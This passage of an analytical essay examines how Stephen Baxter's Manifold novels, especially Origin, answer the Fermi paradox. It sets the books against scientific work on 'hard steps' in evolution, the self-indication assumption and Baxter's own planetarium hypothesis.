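| | *Time* | *Space* | *Origin* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does mind arise? | Once | Almost everywhere that it can | Once in the first universe; the Red Moon then spreads hominids |
| Where are the others? | Nowhere | Around other stars | In parallel universes |
| Why is the sky silent? | Mind is almost impossibly rare | Disasters keep setting everyone back | The Old Ones have arranged it |
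| Can the silence end? | Only if our descendants change history | Yes, and it is ending as the story opens | Only when something crosses between universes |

*Origin* and *Time* both assume that humanity is alone in the first universe. But in *Origin*, Baxter is more hopeful about what happens after hominids appear. Humans and Daemons have both developed advanced technology, on different Earths and with very different bodies. If they share a common ancestor, as the Daemons' reasoning suggests, the step from an ape-like hominid to a technological species cannot be extremely difficult. The nearly impossible step must come somewhere between simple life and the first hominids. In *Time*, Baxter does not say which step is the hard one.

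In one sense, the others are also nearer in *Origin* than in *Space*. The Gaijin have to cross interstellar space to reach us, while the Daemons live on another version of Earth. But no telescope could find the Daemons and no ordinary ship could reach them. A survey of the sky would find no one in *Origin*, just as in *Time*, even though the universe of *Time* has no others and the Manifold has infinitely many places where they could live.

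The biggest difference is that in *Origin* somebody decided the sky should be empty, while in *Time* and *Space* nobody is responsible for it. Smythe finds a further answer in the Daemons' refusal to expand. Their restraint explains why they have not filled their own universe, but it cannot explain our empty sky, because they were never in our universe and we could not see even an expansionist species in theirs.

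The novels differ on whether we should want the silence to end. In *Space*, it lasts only because the current wave of colonists has not reached us yet. TV Tropes describes the later arrivals as destructive, and Smythe says the disasters that stop such waves occur about 100 million years apart. Sellar sums this up as "they're just not here yet" and thinks we should be grateful. In *Time*, by contrast, being alone drives our descendants to despair.

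In *Origin*, the Red Moon ends the silence only briefly. Then it leaves, and Malenfant's Earth is alone again. The World Engine is failing, so there may not be many more visits. The Old Ones' machine is the reason there are other people in the Manifold, and the only way described in the book that humans could have met the Daemons.

### Why the book is called *Origin*

Emma explains the titles in the preface. She imagines a graph of possibilities with two axes, time for humanity's future and space for what else the universe may contain. The axes cross at the origin, and she tells Malenfant that this is where they have ended up. The pattern was easier to see in Britain, where, as Olson notes, the first two books were called simply *Time* and *Space*.

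The first two novels fit the graph well. *Time* follows one species, with no others around, along the time axis to the end of the universe. *Space* fills the space axis with minds, but disasters keep cutting their histories short. Smythe likes the idea but cannot see how the third book fits, because a point at zero on both axes ought to mean no time, no space and perhaps no mind. He wonders whether Baxter is punning on "origin", since the characters learn about their own origins.

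The pun is surely part of it. The graph also makes a little more sense if zero means no neighbours and no progress. Malenfant's universe has no other minds in its sky, and the Runners have lived in the same way for hundreds of thousands of years. The story takes only a few months, while *Space* spans thousands of years. But this reading doesn't account for the Old Ones, who have travelled to the far end of the time axis and back.

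A simpler explanation is that the origin of a graph is the one point on both axes. Baxter wanted the third book to connect the other two, and the Old Ones connect them by turning the single lonely universe of *Time* into a Manifold with room for the crowded one of *Space*. Olson reads the series roughly this way, with *Origin* completing a process that began in the earlier books, although he admits he is not sure he followed it. Smythe sees no good connection between the Downstreamers and the Old Ones.

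### *Phase Space* and the World Engines novels

The collection *Phase Space* includes "Grey Earth", the follow-up story about Nemoto, set decades after *Origin* ends and told from the viewpoint of her friend Mary, a Ham. It also includes "The Gravity Mine", which Olson calls excellent, a story about posthuman beings in the dying universe of *Time*. This second story is useful for readers who find the Downstreamers too remote in the novels.

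Two other stories in *Phase Space* offer different answers to the paradox, which are also spooky but don't involve the hominids or travelling moon of *Origin*. "The Barrier" explores the zoo hypothesis through two old men travelling to the edge of everything in a failing ship. In "Touching Centauri", scientists try to contact another world with a laser and accidentally end their universe.

Baxter returned to Malenfant in *World Engines: Destroyer* (2019), which SF Encyclopedia lists as loosely related to the trilogy. The sequel is *World Engines: Creator* (2020). According to BingeBooks' synopsis of *Creator*, a Russian crew, a British expeditionary force and some strays from the future, all from parallel universes with slightly different histories, are stuck together on an alternate Earth. Powerful beings called the World Engineers have altered the solar system in several of these universes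 and stocked this Earth with dinosaurs and humanity's ancestors.

The later books may not explain *Origin*, because their World Engineers may well be different beings from the Old Ones. The two groups do much the same work, and the World Engineers' name recalls the machine inside the Red Moon. But the World Engineers are still active, whereas the Old Ones seem to have left their machine to fall apart, and dinosaurs would be an odd choice for anyone interested only in human relatives. Baxter gives Malenfant a new history in every Manifold novel, and he may well have done the same for the makers.

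## Whether the answer explains the silence

In *Origin*, our sky is empty because the Old Ones arrange for everyone else to be alone. But the Old Ones were also alone in the first universe, and Baxter does not explain why mind arose only once there, so the novel leaves the same puzzle unsolved for that universe.

### Why mind might be so rare

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, gives a reason to take such a universe seriously. Carter, a physicist, noticed that life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a civilisation, and that the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion. Biology sets the first figure and the physics of stars sets the second, so it is odd that they are so close. He asked how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if nothing cut the process short:

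1. If it takes much less time than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared early in that lifetime, and we did not.
2. If it takes about the same time, two unrelated processes happen to match, which is an unlikely coincidence.
3. If it takes much longer, most planets run out of time. Observers can live only on the lucky ones, and even there they will probably arrive late, as we did.

Carter chose the third option. He concluded that our evolution included one or two very improbable steps, and that civilisations like ours are "exceedingly rare". In a later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defines a "hard" step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available.

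The estimated number of hard steps depends on how late in Earth's habitable period we appeared. If evolution needs *n* hard steps and a planet stays habitable for a time *t*, then on planets where every step happens, the last one comes, on average, at *nt*/(*n* + 1). Carter at first assumed that Earth would stay habitable for the Sun's full 10 billion years, which puts us near the halfway point and suggests one step. Climate modellers now expect the brightening Sun to end complex life in roughly a billion years. That puts us about 80% of the way through, and the best fit is then four steps.

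Carter expected science fiction writers to dislike his conclusion, since it left little hope of alien signals, let alone visits. But some had reached it before him. In *Where Was Everybody?*, a 2012 paper on Olaf Stapledon, Baxter points out that Stapledon made life and mind so rare in *Last and First Men* (1930) that humanity is alone for ever.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) quantified the argument in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They considered four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. For each one, they first treated every order of magnitude of waiting time as equally likely, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, allowing for the selection effect that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study fossils.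 After the update, 99.97% of the probability was on rates that give a planet like ours less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. About 89% was on rates that give it less than one chance in 10²⁴, which would probably leave us alone in the observable universe.

Some of this comes from the starting assumptions. Before any fossil dates went in, the same two figures were already 82% and 29%. The upper limit of 10¹⁹ years is also arbitrary, and fossils can't distinguish a very long average wait from an even longer one. But changing the limit doesn't easily reverse the result. To give even a 10% probability that intelligence has better than a one-in-ten chance, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have to assume that each of the four transitions takes at most about 16 billion years on average.

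In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps. A step can look unique because other species that took it died out without trace, or because the first species to take it kept others from doing the same. They give the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired photosynthesis by taking in bacteria roughly 100 million years ago. Many biologists had thought this happened only once, in the ancestors of algae and plants. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out early, we would probably never have known about them.

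They attribute our late arrival to oxygen. People need at least half of today's level to live anywhere permanently, and the air has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of the Earth's history. This explains why we did not appear two billion years ago, but not why we took most of the last 400 million years to appear. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. He accepts that the planet needed time to change between steps, but after adding 1.5 billion years of such delays to the formula, he still gets two or three hard steps, including our own intelligence.

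Astronomers may be able to settle part of this. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson expects us to find almost none, because he thinks oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step.

In *Origin* the extremely hard step must come before the first hominids, yet all eight published lists that Mills and colleagues compare include human intelligence as a hard step. The novel is closer to the view of Mills and colleagues themselves, who suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives, and that our species then drove the others to extinction. The Red Moon prevents such extinctions by putting the rivals on different Earths. Transplanting hominids is also a far better way for the Old Ones to get more minds than waiting for another planet to evolve its own.

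The first universe is therefore believable, but Baxter hasn't explained it. Carter's argument gives us reason to think intelligence is rare, without showing which steps toward it are hard or why.

### A Manifold without makers

Suppose that a vast number of universes exist and that nobody made them. To use invented numbers, if civilisations arise independently at an average of one per million universes, we would expect about two million civilisations in two trillion universes, but only about one universe with two of them. Each civilisation would have about a one-in-a-million chance of sharing its universe with another, so nearly all of them would see an empty sky without anyone having planned it.

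Even a single universe will do if it is large enough. Carter remarks that in an infinite universe, even the most exceptional cases of rapid evolution must exist somewhere.

Baxter could answer that the universes need an origin and that in the novel the Old Ones made them, but the Old Ones need explaining too. If a universe has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a mind and theirs was the only universe, they were a one-in-a-million fluke. If many universes already existed, it is no surprise that one of them produced a mind, but then we don't need the Old Ones to explain why there are many. *Time* handles this better, because the universe where humans are alone comes after a line of mindless ones, which count as earlier attempts.

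The Red Moon does explain why the separated minds are related, which would be astonishing if they had arisen independently. But we have never met a Daemon, and the hominids we know about evidently evolved on Earth, so in our case the Red Moon would explain something that nobody has observed.

One way to argue from our own existence to something like the Manifold is to use the self-indication assumption, a rule that favours theories in proportion to the number of observers they predict. If one theory predicts ten civilisations and another predicts ten billion, then under this rule our existence favours the second by a billion to one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that the rule would support almost any theory with enough people in it, such as one in which every planet has an unimaginable number of copies on "other planes". This is close to a description of the Manifold. But the rule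 wouldn't help Baxter much, because it also favours universes where minds arise easily. In such a universe we should have neighbours, so the Fermi paradox would remain.

### The crowded universe and the Red Moon's route

The universe of *Space* is hard to reconcile with this account. Intelligence appears there almost everywhere it can, and the Red Moon is not responsible. Smythe explains that the Gaijin, for instance, evolved from metallic single cells on an iron world. If intelligence arose only once in the first universe, it is odd that it arose so easily in one of the universes made from that one.

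Perhaps the Old Ones varied the laws of physics, so that the hard steps are easy in some universes. Smythe suggests that *Manifold: Space* might take place in one of the unsafe universes, with many aliens but no humans. But *Manifold: Space* has humans, including a version of Malenfant, so the Old Ones did not keep all humans somewhere safe.

Crowded universes also change what a typical civilisation should expect. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that one universe in every million holds a billion minds and the rest hold one each. About 999 in every thousand minds then live in the crowded universe, and most civilisations have neighbours. Baxter's best reply is that the sky in *Space* is also quiet for most of each cycle, but that silence is due to the disasters rather than the Old Ones.

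The Red Moon's timetable is a bigger problem. An uneven route would explain how the moon can return to us every 30,000 years and still be new to the Daemons. If it stops for three months at a time, it makes about 120,000 stops between visits to us, so it could follow a long circuit that usually misses them. It is harder to explain why it reaches the Daemons straight after leaving us, a coincidence Olson calls "terribly improbable", unless the Old Ones set the route so that humans and Daemons would meet before the World Engine failed.

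A single delivery by the Red Moon could populate any number of universes, because if it leaves hominids on an Earth and that universe later splits many times, they will be in every branch. Without branching, one Red Moon might seem too few for an infinite Manifold, since it would make only 40 million visits in ten million years of three-month stops.

Baxter can therefore answer most of these objections, but he needs a separate assumption for nearly every one. Olson's biggest complaint about the three novels is that they seem contrived. He thinks the basic idea is great but calls the implementation "clunky".

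### Could everyone simply stay at home?

The Daemons' refusal to expand suggests a simpler answer, although Smythe detects in it "a whiff" of the idea that primitive societies are better. If every advanced species made the same choice, the Galaxy would be quiet even if the Old Ones had not intervened.

Hart's objection applies here, since one expanding civilisation would be enough to break the silence. If each of a thousand civilisations had a 99% chance of never expanding, the chance that none of them expanded would be about one in 23,000. If each had a 99.9% chance, that figure would rise to about 37%, but few people would be that confident about the future of any species.

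A better version of the answer is that expansion is self-destructive. In Manekato's parable, the daughter who burns the family Farm also ends her own lineage. If ambitious species usually ruin themselves, the ones that last will be the restrained ones, even without any agreement among them. But the ruin would have to come early, because a species that had settled a few other planetary systems could survive a disaster at home.

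Even the Daemons cannot all be relied on to show restraint, and one as ambitious as Renemenagota might be enough to break the silence. If the Galaxy held only a handful of civilisations, restraint could keep it quiet, but we would still need to explain why there were so few.

### The planetarium hypothesis

Baxter published a different answer in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society* in the same year as *Origin*. *The Planetarium Hypothesis* (Baxter, 2001) suggests that we may be living in an artificial universe, perhaps a virtual-reality "planetarium", whose designers want us to think the real one is empty. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox VII* describes the designers as aliens who take great pains to hide from us.

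Baxter uses quantum physics and thermodynamics to estimate the energy needed for simulations of different sizes and qualities. A civilisation that controlled the energy of a galaxy could perfectly simulate a world containing our present civilisation. But no conceivable machine could keep a connected human culture about 100 light years across inside a perfect simulation.

We could therefore test the idea by spreading out. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach 50 light years in every direction in 500 years. If the settlers stayed in touch and nobody noticed anything wrong, we could rule out a perfect simulation, but not a less demanding one that filled in details only where somebody was looking. The designers might also stop us before we got that far.

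The planetarium hypothesis and *Origin* both meet Hart's objection by letting one group decide for everybody. But the sky in *Origin* is real, and the Old Ones don't have to maintain an illusion because there is nobody else in our universe to hide.

This also makes *Origin* harder to test. The Red Moon's tides would have wrecked coastlines all over the world every 30,000 years or so, and geologists have found no sign of this. But Baxter could say that the Red Moon never came to our Earth.

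An alien signal wouldn't settle the matter either. It would refute *Time*, but if the Manifold includes crowded universes like the one in *Space*, we might be living in one of those. *Origin* is compatible with our finding aliens or finding none. The search for oxygen on other planets bears on whether intelligence is rare, but even if oxygen were common, the improbable step that Baxter needs could come later.

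### What Baxter and his critics think

Baxter told Palmer that he finds a universe like the one where the Manifold begins "absurd", but Carter's argument is a good reason to distrust that feeling, because we were bound to find ourselves on a planet with intelligent life, however rare such planets are.

He was also too confident that searches so far rule out a civilisation like ours on this side of the Galaxy's core. Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for alien signals are not puzzled by finding none, because they have searched so little of what they could.

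Publishers Weekly advises readers who want more thought-provoking science fiction to look elsewhere. This seems harsh for a book with so many ideas, but the reviewer also complains that when various characters speculate about evolution, "somewhat disappointingly they all reach the same conclusion". This is a weakness in a novel whose answer depends so much on inference. The characters never meet the Old Ones and have to work out what happened from a broken machine and some missing fossils. It would have helped if one of them had disagreed and asked whether the sky would look any different if nobody had planned it.
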